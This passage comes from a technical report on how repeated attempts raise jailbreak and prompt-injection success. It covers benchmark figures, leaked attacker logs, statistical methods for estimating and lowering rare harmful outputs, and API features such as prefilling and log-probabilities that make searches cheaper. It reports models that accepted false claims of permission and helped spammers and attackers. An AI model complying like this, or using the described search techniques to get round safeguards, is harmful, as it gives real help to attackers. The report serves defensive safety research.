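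Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since a real attacker can't train on the exact situation they will face and risks detection with each attempt. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from replies by Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier blocks a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the blocked requests too, because it answered only those that the classifier didn't block.

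These figures also change between cards. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with thinking enabled. The September card gives 27 for what appears to be the same attacker. Gray Swan had found an error in how earlier tests set the thinking option, and the September results also count replies from the fallback model.

Results also depend a lot on what the model is doing. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts in a coding task never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind have 14 scenarios, so each scenario probably accounts for about seven percentage points. In the September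 version, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of the 14 scenarios.

No results broken down by number of attempts appear to be public for three of the newest models (Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

### Users who ask for harmful help

A model can resist most prompt injections by treating everything on a web page as information, not instructions. But it has to take instructions from its user, so resistance to prompt injection may not carry over to jailbreaks.

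One test in the September card comes closer to measuring jailbreaks. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests to carry out as coding agents, ten times each, without the extra safeguards that may apply in its products. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, refused 90.3% of the time, and Opus 5 refused 83.6%.

These averages don't measure how much repeated attempts raise the success rate. For Mythos 5.1, ASR@10 would be about 10% if the model always helped with the same six requests, and about 64% if it helped with each request 9.7% of the time. Anthropic already has ten results for each request, so it could publish ASR@10 without running more tests.

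OpenAI's figures have the same gap. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a single refusal rate doesn't show whether the remaining 8.5% are always the same requests. OpenAI also reports in its safety overview that Astra resists jailbreaks better over longer exchanges.

### Single prompts and conversations

Attackers can also continue a conversation after a refusal. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models for Cisco. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Three of the results are below. The last column shows what five independent tries at the single-prompt rate would achieve, with five chosen only for illustration.

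| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack | Five independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 63.1% |

Having several chances could account for nearly all of the increase for Opus 4.5, but probably not for GPT-5.4. The last column overstates the effect of extra chances, because some requests are harder than others. The rest of the increase may come from the conversation making later requests more persuasive, or from better prompts in the multi-turn attacks.

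The two tests clearly differ in more than the number of tries. Extra tries at the same request can't reduce an attacker's overall chance of success, but on Amazon's Nova Lite the success rate was 34.7 percentage points lower for multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative, not causal. Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 points in one direction or the other, which supports testing both ways, but the study doesn't show how much an attacker gains from continuing a conversation.

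A model's settings mattered about as much as the type of attack. The multi-turn success rate on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.8 percentage points lower with reasoning on than with it off. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that finished products add, and the Claude and GPT versions they used are now out of date.

### What attackers' logs contain

Researchers' tests show what a determined search can achieve, but not whether criminals use one. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, studied prompt logs and other files from people who used AI coding tools for hacking and fraud. The hackers had accidentally exposed the files online and relied mostly on closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

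Talos found no elaborate encoding or other sophisticated tricks. Usually the person claimed to have permission or to own the systems involved, and the model complied. In one case, the model first objected to a man's bulk e-mail operation because the recipients had never signed up. He then claimed that they were former users of his own site. The model accepted this without evidence and explained away the file names that contradicted his claim.

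The logs also include a case where someone building a tool to flood servers with traffic kept arguing after the model began to object. The model kept objecting, but by then it had already supplied the basic tool. In another case, a person gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. This limits what any closed model's refusals can achieve, because for some tasks switching models is easier than making hundreds of attempts.

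These cases fit Franco's finding that a plausible framing works better than a disguise and that most successes come early. If one unsupported claim is enough, an attacker has no reason to automate a search. But Talos could only study people careless enough to expose their files, and most of its material came from coding tools. Someone who used a script to draw thousands of samples from an API might leave different traces. Attackers might also search more as models get better at rejecting simple claims.

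Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* describes an intrusion campaign against Mexican government bodies in which the attackers had to work harder. The recovered logs contain jailbreak attempts and repeatedly revised prompts. The attackers took about 150 gigabytes of data. Revising prompts by hand is very different from automated sampling, and neither set of logs shows how common either practice is.

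### Harmful answers and useful answers

Most of the success rates above for harmful requests count answers that a judge considers harmful, whether or not an attacker could use them. This matters for Franco's 45.6% success rate for psychological manipulation on Fable 5.1. Franco read some of the confirmed answers from the persuasion attack and found that roughly a fifth opened with a refusal or a defensive or educational framing, then supplied the substance anyway. One reply declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things "to recognise".

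Franco is right to count such answers as failed refusals and to warn that a reader who looks only at the opening will misjudge them. But similar lists are probably easy to find in books about abusive relationships, so the answer may add little to what the person could already do. Working ransomware would add much more. But Franco's judges assessed only the text, and Franco didn't run the code, so the 26.7% for phishing and ransomware on Opus 4.8 is an upper limit on the rate of practically useful answers.

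Developers make the same distinction when they dispute a reported jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher shared examples of supposed jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs didn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past its safeguards. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't check the review because the usage data is private.

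The logs that Talos recovered show more of what happens after a model complies. The bulk e-mail system failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, so Gmail began to limit its messages. Much of the model's work was repairing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. Another person used AI to build a tool for stealing passwords and access keys, but some of its features didn't work as advertised. Novices generally ended up with limited programs that they couldn't improve, while skilled users built highly effective ones.

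Skill therefore affects how many attempts an attacker needs. An expert can recognise and repair a nearly correct answer, while a novice has to keep sampling until the model produces one that works without changes.

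## Estimating and reducing the probability of rare harmful answers

A developer has several advantages over an attacker in finding rare harmful answers. It needs only computing time to sample, it doesn't risk having its account closed, and it can read the model's token probabilities and internal signals. It can use these to estimate the probability p of a harmful answer even when p is too small to show up in an ordinary test, and then try to reduce p through training.

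### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer samples n answers to one prompt and finds none of them harmful. The largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −log(0.05) is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 clean answers, the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.3%. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a two-sided version, the Clopper–Pearson interval. It reserves half of the 5% for a lower limit, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n.

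These limits are weak protection against someone with a large budget. The last column below shows the chance of success for an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts at the same prompt, if p is as high as the test allows:

| Clean answers (n) | Upper limit on p | Attacker's chance with 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3% |

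To show that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of success with a single prompt, the developer needs about 584,000 clean answers to that prompt, or 58 for every attempt the attacker can make.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a short test misses. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models in plain words, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests with at least one answer that an automatic judge flagged:

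| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

False alarms probably account for some of the second column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe requests at least once. But the low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that this judge errs less often, at least on those models' refusals.

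### Adding up the branches

If the developer can read token probabilities, it doesn't have to wait for a harmful answer to come up. It can add up the probabilities of the harmful branches in the tree of possible answers, as Kapoor and colleagues did for four models that all refused under greedy decoding. They call the method bounded continuation analysis, and the quantity they want is

H = sum of P(y | x) over all openings y of L tokens that a judge labels harmful

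The full tree is far too large to label, so at each step the search keeps the fewest top tokens that together cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two. After eight steps, there are at most 256 openings to label. The branches that are kept retain their original probabilities, and everything cut off counts as unknown. If the labels are right, the total probability of the openings labeled harmful is therefore a lower limit on the chance of a harmful opening.

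The four models' hidden harmful probabilities differed by two orders of magnitude, but only because Mistral 7B's was so high.

Bounded continuation analysis can miss rare answers because of its cut-off. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% or more, the method follows no other token at that step. A model that opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time and helps the other 0.1% could therefore get a score of zero. The method is good at finding fairly common harmful answers that greedy decoding hides, but poor at finding the one-in-a-thousand answer that a persistent attacker is waiting for.

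Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but look for unlikely branches. They compare the model's internal signals on harmful and harmless answers, and first explore branches whose signals are more like those on harmful answers. If the signals are misleading, the search may miss harmful branches, but the probabilities of those it finds still add up to a valid lower limit on p.

One test on Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1 allowed 1,000 tokens of output. Ordinary sampling fit about 70 short answers into that budget and found no harmful ones, which put the probability of a harmful answer, p, between zero and 5.2%. The tree search put p above roughly 4 in 10 million, which rules out zero but leaves the two limits a factor of about 100,000 apart. The judge only checked for words on a list, so the lower limit is on how often those words appear, not on how often the model gives useful help.

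### Sampling from a less safe copy

Importance sampling gives an actual estimate instead of a limit. The developer samples from a different distribution, Q, that produces harmful answers much more often, then corrects for having done so:

p = average over samples y from Q of [P(y) / Q(y)] × h(y)

Here h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and Q gives the same answer half the time. Each harmful sample from Q then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 samples from Q will be harmful, so their weights add up to about 250/5,000, or 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the real model's rate of about one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the real model would most likely have produced no harmful ones.

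*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes an early test of this approach on toy models of one, two and four layers. The randomness came from the prompts, which were random tokens, and each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

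Two of their methods used importance sampling over prompts, one of them with a Metropolis–Hastings search. The other two, called activation extrapolation, don't search for prompts that produce the target token. The main one splits the model's final internal state for each sample into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part across the samples. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, some of which may produce the target token even if no real sample did.

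Importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling. But importance sampling works only if its search can find prompts that trigger the behaviour, so it may fail in the same cases where developers can't find such prompts by attacking the model. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation for this reason.

Their scoring rule penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. An estimate 100 times too low receives a penalty of 94 points, and one 100 times too high receives 3.6. This makes sense for safety, although *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that overestimates have drawbacks too, such as sending auditors after the wrong problems.

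Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to real chat models and whole answers. To get Q, they add a vector to the model's internal signals that makes it less likely to refuse. They then bring this unsafe copy closer to the original, either by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. The ideal Q would be the model's own distribution restricted to harmful answers, which is what an attacker gets from rejection sampling.

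With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method reportedly needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. For much smaller probabilities, there is nothing to check the estimates against. If the unsafe copy rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the real model would write, the estimate can be far too low without any warning sign.

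### Forecasting the worst prompt

The methods so far mostly deal with one prompt at a time, but a deployed model gets millions of different ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict the most dangerous prompt in a large deployment from a small sample. It calls p, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, that prompt's elicitation probability.

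Let Q(n) be the value that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is roughly the highest p to expect among n prompts. To extrapolate it, the researchers convert each p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called Gumbel. The logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is then close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. At the score that one prompt in n exceeds, that share is 1/n, so

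−log n = aψ + b, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints this last step with the sign of b reversed.) Converting back to probabilities gives

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as a power of n. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample.

For example, suppose the highest probability of a harmful answer is about one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the forecast multiplies the exponent by two thirds for every further tenfold increase in prompts. This gives an exponent of −2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million. A developer who saw nothing above one in 10,000 in testing could therefore expect a large deployment to include prompts that produce harmful answers fairly often.

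To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They ran the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most tests they computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling.

The paper uses samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the paper's main case, which forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

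For the average error to be that large, the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than one order of magnitude must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. These misses were mostly among tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, so they at least tend to err on the cautious side.

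They also forecast the chance of at least one success when someone tries each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_n)

Estimates made from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer across many prompts could be high even when no single prompt worked often, just as it can be across repeated attempts at one prompt.

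A fixed sentence is only a proxy for harmful help, because a model can word the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword. Their average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, and they correctly predicted three times in four whether any prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time. The test required at least a million answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could reduce this number, and Angell and colleagues have since built a method for it.

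### Training against rare answers

A developer who finds that p is too high can train the model further, but ordinary reinforcement learning runs into the same sampling problem, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer during training. If p is one in a million and each training step uses 250 answers, the bad answer comes up about once every 4,000 steps. As p falls, bad answers come up less often, so the model gets less training on its remaining failures.

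Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, get round this by training a second model to produce the bad answers. Their method, RePULSe, minimises

−(average reward of the model's own answers) + λ × (average of log P(y) over bad answers y)

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second pushes down the probability of bad answers, and λ sets how much this counts. The bad answers come from the distribution

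σ(y) = P(y) × e^(−k × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and a larger k favours worse answers. This is the reward-weighted target of Monte Carlo search with the sign flipped, so training concentrates on bad answers that the model might really give. The second model only approximates σ, so the researchers reweight its samples, and it keeps learning as the main model changes.

The simplest experiment with RePULSe used DistilGPT2, one prompt and answers of two tokens. This setup was small enough to calculate the exact probability of an answer containing any word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept reducing it with almost the same average reward.

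The more realistic experiments used SmolLM, with 135 million parameters and answers of at most 20 tokens, and Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters and answers of at most 100 tokens. The 20,000 training prompts mixed harmful and ordinary requests. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold. The researchers compared RePULSe with two standard reinforcement learning methods (PPO and REINFORCE), a version of REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe without the second model.

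All methods got the same number of samples. RePULSe used half of its samples for the second model, so its main model got half as many updates. Even so, it achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad answers, most clearly on SmolLM, where that probability was already low.

It is unclear whether this would work on a leading model. Zhao and colleagues expect the second model to have more trouble learning when the main model starts out safer, because there would be fewer bad answers to learn from. They also checked each trained Llama model on only 10,000 answers, so a model that gave no bad answers in the test could still have had a rate of up to 0.03%. A developer who used the method on a capable model would also have to guard the second model closely, because it is built to write harmful answers.

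### What a tenfold cut buys

If training divides a small p by ten, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. For a p that falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000:

| Attempts (N) | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | about 100% | 99.995% |

The reduction in the probability of a harmful answer helps a lot against someone with 1,000 attempts but hardly at all against someone with 100,000, so it works best when combined with a limit on attempts.

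When p varies across a set of requests, cutting every p tenfold shifts the whole curve, so ASR@10,000 falls to roughly the previous ASR@1,000. In the earlier example with α = 0.4, it falls from 95.8% to about 89.4%. The attacker still breaks most of the requests because many had a p far higher than an attacker with 10,000 attempts needed.

All of this assumes that training cuts p by the same factor on every prompt, including the best ones an attacker can find. Suppose that 99 in 100 wordings of a request succeed 0.1% of the time and the remaining one succeeds 10% of the time, and that training cuts the first rate to 0.01% but leaves the second unchanged. A developer who tests a typical wording will see a tenfold improvement. But an attacker who tries a new wording each time will need 910 attempts on average instead of 503, which is less than twice as many. Once the attacker finds the wording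 that training didn't affect, repeating it will still succeed 10% of the time.

### Prompts that the attacker chooses

Real models do vary this much between wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive. Rewording often changed the estimated p by several orders of magnitude. On Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate for one request for help spreading xenophobia rose from about one in 10 million to 28% under its most effective rewording. That is an extreme case, and the lower figure is too small to verify. But a tenfold cut in p gives little protection if one of 25 rewordings like these can raise it a millionfold.

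Deliberate jailbreaks can also change which model looks safest. Kapoor and colleagues compared the hidden harmful probability for plain requests with the highest value they found using 18 known jailbreak templates:

| Model | Plain request | Best of 18 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.144 |

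On plain requests, the Qwen models look about 50 times safer than Mistral, but with the templates they look slightly worse. A training method that improved Mistral's result on plain requests to match Qwen's would have seemed very successful, yet it would have done nothing to stop an attacker with a list of well-known jailbreaks.

Forecasts have the same weakness. Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in the test and in deployment come from the same source, and say they didn't study attackers who adapt. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case for new prompts, but they split their 7,725 rewordings at random, so most of the new prompts were other versions of requests already in the sample. Neither study shows what happens when someone invents a new kind of jailbreak.

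Even with a fixed source of prompts, a tenfold cut in p can increase the number of prompts an attacker has to search by more or less than ten times. In the forecasting example above, the attacker needed about 1,000 prompts to find one with a p of one in 10,000, and would need about 5,100 after the cut. Finding one with a p of one in 500 would take about 144,000 prompts instead of 10,000. The increase depends on how quickly prompts become rarer as p rises, which the developer has to measure separately from the average p.

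The best check is to attack the model again after training, with a search that can adapt to the new version. Replaying old jailbreaks is easier, but training may have taught the model to refuse those and little else. Zhao and colleagues ran a fresh GCG attack on each of their trained models, then sampled 1,000 answers to every prompt the attack produced. RePULSe seemed to lower the success rate, but the test covered only ten harmful requests.

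Developers can broaden these searches by using information that attackers lack. Kapoor and colleagues ran two tree searches for jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B, one guided by a judge's scores and the other by each prompt's hidden probability of a harmful answer. The judge-guided search succeeded in 57% of runs, and at least one of the two succeeded in 78%. Any second search would produce part of that gain, since running both takes twice the effort. Choosing the final prompt by its hidden probability worked badly, succeeding in only 24% of runs, although the search had found a working prompt in 58%.

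A failed search doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. Activation extrapolation is appealing because it could in theory estimate a risk without finding any prompt that triggers it. But Wu and Hilton tested it only on models with at most four layers, and even with a fixed source of prompts, the methods that searched for examples did better.

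## What the API reveals and lets users control

A developer can read a model's token probabilities directly, but customers see them only if the API returns them. With text alone, two refusals can look identical even if one prompt is a hundred times more likely to work than the other. With token probabilities, an attacker could rank failed prompts and keep the better ones. Published attacks have used these probabilities, including one from 2024 that Hughes and colleagues cite.

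Other API features don't return a score but make each attempt cheaper or more likely to succeed. All of them have ordinary uses, so removing one would also inconvenience legitimate users.

### Log-probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithm of each token's probability, often with a short list of the most likely alternatives. Developers use these values to measure a model's confidence when it classifies documents, or to send uncertain answers to a person.

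An attacker who can only count successes needs roughly 100,000 attempts to estimate a success probability of one in a thousand to within about 10%. A log-probability can give a related figure in one attempt. Suppose a prompt works once in a million attempts, and one random change in ten doubles its chance of working. An attacker who could see that chance exactly would need 17 doublings, or about 170 calls, to raise it above one in ten. Repeating the original prompt would take a million attempts on average to succeed once.

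Real log-probabilities are less informative than that. A very unlikely token may not appear in the list of alternatives, and a model can start helpfully and then refuse. Reasoning models add more noise because they write out their thinking before they answer. The probability of the answer's first token depends on that thinking, which changes from one attempt to the next.

Withdrawing log-probabilities also hurts outside testers. For example, an independent auditor can't use Kapoor and colleagues' method to look for harmful answers hidden behind a closed model's refusals.

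As a compromise, a provider could return only the chosen token's log-probability, rounded to two decimal places. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 99.9%, its log-probability is −0.001. If the probability falls to 99.8%, the log-probability is −0.002. Both round to zero, so an attacker wouldn't see that the chance of some other opening had doubled. A developer could still tell a 60% classification from a 90% one. The protection would weaken once the other openings had a combined probability of more than about half a percent, but by then the attacker could make progress anyway by counting how often attempts succeed.

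### Biases on chosen tokens

A token bias adds a fixed amount to a token's raw score before the software picks the next token. At temperature 1, adding b multiplies the token's odds by e^b, so a bias of 2 multiplies them by about seven. Developers use biases to ban a word or to restrict answers to a few labels.

A user who can bias which tokens the model picks at the start of an answer can make a refusal less likely without changing the prompt. This raises p, the chance of success, on every attempt. The effect is limited if the model tends to start refusing again later in the answer. If the API doesn't offer token biases, developers can ask for the same restrictions in the prompt, but the model may not always follow them.

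Biases reveal more when an API also returns log-probabilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, March 2024) showed that customers could combine the two to recover part of a closed model's weights. A model calculates its scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so enough complete sets of scores reveal the length of that list and the layer of weights that turns it into scores. Recovering this layer for two small OpenAI models cost less than $20.

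OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. One defence the paper proposed was to reject requests that use both features at once. This makes stealing the weights more expensive but does little to prevent jailbreaks, since a search for harmful answers can use log-probabilities alone.

### Writing the start of the answer

Some APIs allow prefilling, where the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists what people used it for: setting the output format, skipping introductory remarks, continuing an interrupted answer, repeating reminders and avoiding unwanted refusals.

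Prefilling can reduce the number of attempts a search needs more than any other feature here. Suppose a model begins its response helpfully once in a thousand attempts, and 60% of those openings lead to a harmful answer. Ordinary attempts then succeed 0.06% of the time, so the attacker needs about 1,700 on average. If the attacker could supply the opening and the model treated it as its own, they would need fewer than two on average.

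Safety training can reduce this risk by teaching the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. If it cut the success rate from 60% to 1%, an attacker using prefilled requests would need a hundred attempts on average to succeed.

Prefilling also lets a customer restart an answer from the middle, as the Monte Carlo searches over answers require.

Legitimate users can replace most of what they lose. Anthropic recommends structured outputs for making answers fit a given format, and clear instructions for avoiding unwanted refusals. To continue an interrupted answer, the user can quote it in a new message. The model then processes the quotation as part of the request and may or may not continue it.

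Forced tool use is a similar control. Some APIs let the developer require the model to call a tool, which is a function such as a weather lookup. The model then can't begin with an ordinary written refusal, although it might still refuse inside the call. Sonnet 5.5 rejects forced tool use, so a program that depends on a call now has to handle cases where the model answers in text instead.

For newer Claude models, the API also checks whether anything before a saved piece of the model's thinking has changed. If it has, the API rejects the request or drops the thinking. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Fable 5.2 enforces this for every account. Someone searching through conversations therefore can't keep the model's earlier reasoning while rewriting the messages that led to it. They can still start new conversations, so the check doesn't limit simple repeated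 sampling. Developers who shorten long histories to save money have to adapt their programs.

### Temperature and success

Developers lower the temperature to get consistent results, for example when extracting data from invoices, and raise it to get varied ones. Two related settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

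Hughes and colleagues ran their attack again at temperature 0. On text, the success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had reached only 50% at temperature 1. The drops for the other text models were between these two. Success rates fell more for recorded speech. The researchers suggest that the systems may filter audio heavily before the model receives it, which would weaken the effect of changing the recording and make the attack depend more on random sampling.

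Biroli predicts how much the temperature should matter. In the barrier model from that paper, a variation of a request succeeds with probability

p(T) = e^(−α − η/T)

Here α is the part of the barrier that belongs to the request, and η, which is never negative, is the part that depends on the variation. Only η changes in importance with temperature. If p(1) is the probability at temperature 1, then

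p(T) = e^(−α(1 − 1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T)

A simpler rule would let temperature act on the whole barrier, which gives p(1)^(1/T). The table compares them, using α = 1.81, the average that Biroli estimated for Qwen2.5 3B:

| Temperature | Weak variation | Strong variation | Weak variation, simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 6.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 0.4% | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
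| 1.25 | 1.7% | 11.0% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 2.5% | 11.8% | 4.6% |

Halving the temperature cuts the weak variation's chance by a factor of 16 but the strong one's by less than half. An attacker who has already found a good wording would therefore lose little.

Biroli tested the formula on 100 harmful requests, with 100 variations of each and 300 answers per variation at each of the four other temperatures in the table. The formula's predictions from the data at temperature 1 had errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than the simpler rule's. However, the test used one small open model and the Granite judge, and most of that judge's flags on this model were false alarms, so the formula may partly describe how temperature affects false alarms.

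The formula also can't hold all the way down to temperature 0. It implies that lowering the temperature never makes a variation more likely to succeed. But the successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues sent again worked slightly more often at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, and Larsen's small models complied least at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature favours whatever the model is most likely to write, which for some prompts is the harmful answer.

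### The same prompt and the same answer

Repeating a refused prompt at temperature 0 rarely works. When Hughes and colleagues sent unaltered requests 500 times at that setting, the success rate barely rose.

Changing the wording brings the odds back. Suppose that, at temperature 0, one wording in 200 gets a harmful answer. No single wording is a gamble any more, but the attacker doesn't know which ones work, so each new wording is. After 500 randomly chosen wordings, the chance of at least one success is

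1 − (1 − 1/200)^500 ≈ 92%

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with p replaced by the share of wordings that work. Deterministic answers also have a drawback for the provider. A prompt that used to work 15% of the time might now never work or always work, and anyone who finds one that always works can share it.

Rounding makes hosted models vary slightly at temperature 0, but it can only change the choice between tokens whose scores are almost equal. If a refusal's opening is 999 times as likely as a helpful one, its raw score is higher by 6.9, far too much for rounding to overturn. A near-tie later in the answer can still change the text that follows. Hughes and colleagues thought this noise contributed little to their success at temperature 0 compared with the changes to the prompts.

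A fixed seed is another way to make answers repeatable. The seed determines the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens, so in principle the same prompt and seed give the same answer at any temperature. Developers use seeds to debug programs and repeat tests. OpenAI introduced the setting in 2023 but said only that it would try to make results repeatable.

Letting users choose the seed hardly affects a search, because an attacker can pick a new one for every attempt. It could help the developer, since a report that included the seed might let them reproduce a rare jailbreak at once. If the provider instead assigned one seed to each prompt, repeating a prompt would be as pointless as it is at temperature 0. But users who asked for another draft would get the same one back, and attackers could still reword their prompts.

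Providers could also apply a top-p limit themselves. With a limit of 99%, if the refusal's opening had a probability of 99.9% and another opening had the remaining 0.1%, the second would never appear, however often the prompt was repeated. A reworded prompt that raised its probability above 1% could still produce it. The limit would also remove some of the variety that people want in fiction or brainstorming.

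### Several answers per call

Some APIs can return several answers to one request. Developers use this to choose the best of several drafts or the most common answer. The provider has to process the prompt only once, so the extra answers take less computation than separate requests would.

Attackers usually do better by trying new wordings than by drawing more answers to the same one. In the earlier example, one altered version in 100 succeeds 30% of the time and the rest never do. Drawing ten answers to one random version has a 1% chance of success, compared with 3% for drawing one answer to each of ten versions. Biroli proves that when every answer costs the same, drawing one answer per wording is always at least as good as drawing several.

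Sampling several answers per wording can save money when a new prompt is expensive to process. Biroli calculates that, for Qwen2.5 3B, it does so once processing a prompt costs more than about 5% as much as writing an answer. Even if the two cost the same, the best number of answers per wording is only about four. At Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a 100-token prompt costs 4% as much as a 500-token answer. Shorter answers, such as most refusals, would raise that percentage, but the possible saving is still small.

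Removing the feature would do little to slow a search, because users could send the same request several times, paying for the input each time. A provider that keeps the feature needs to count answers, not just calls, when it limits attempts.

### Reasoning text and refusal labels

If customers could read a model's thinking, they could also learn which of two refused prompts came closer to working, because identical refusals might have very different reasoning behind them. Sonnet 5.5 omits the text of its thinking by default and offers summaries on request. Anthropic may also block requests that ask the model to reproduce its reasoning in the answer.

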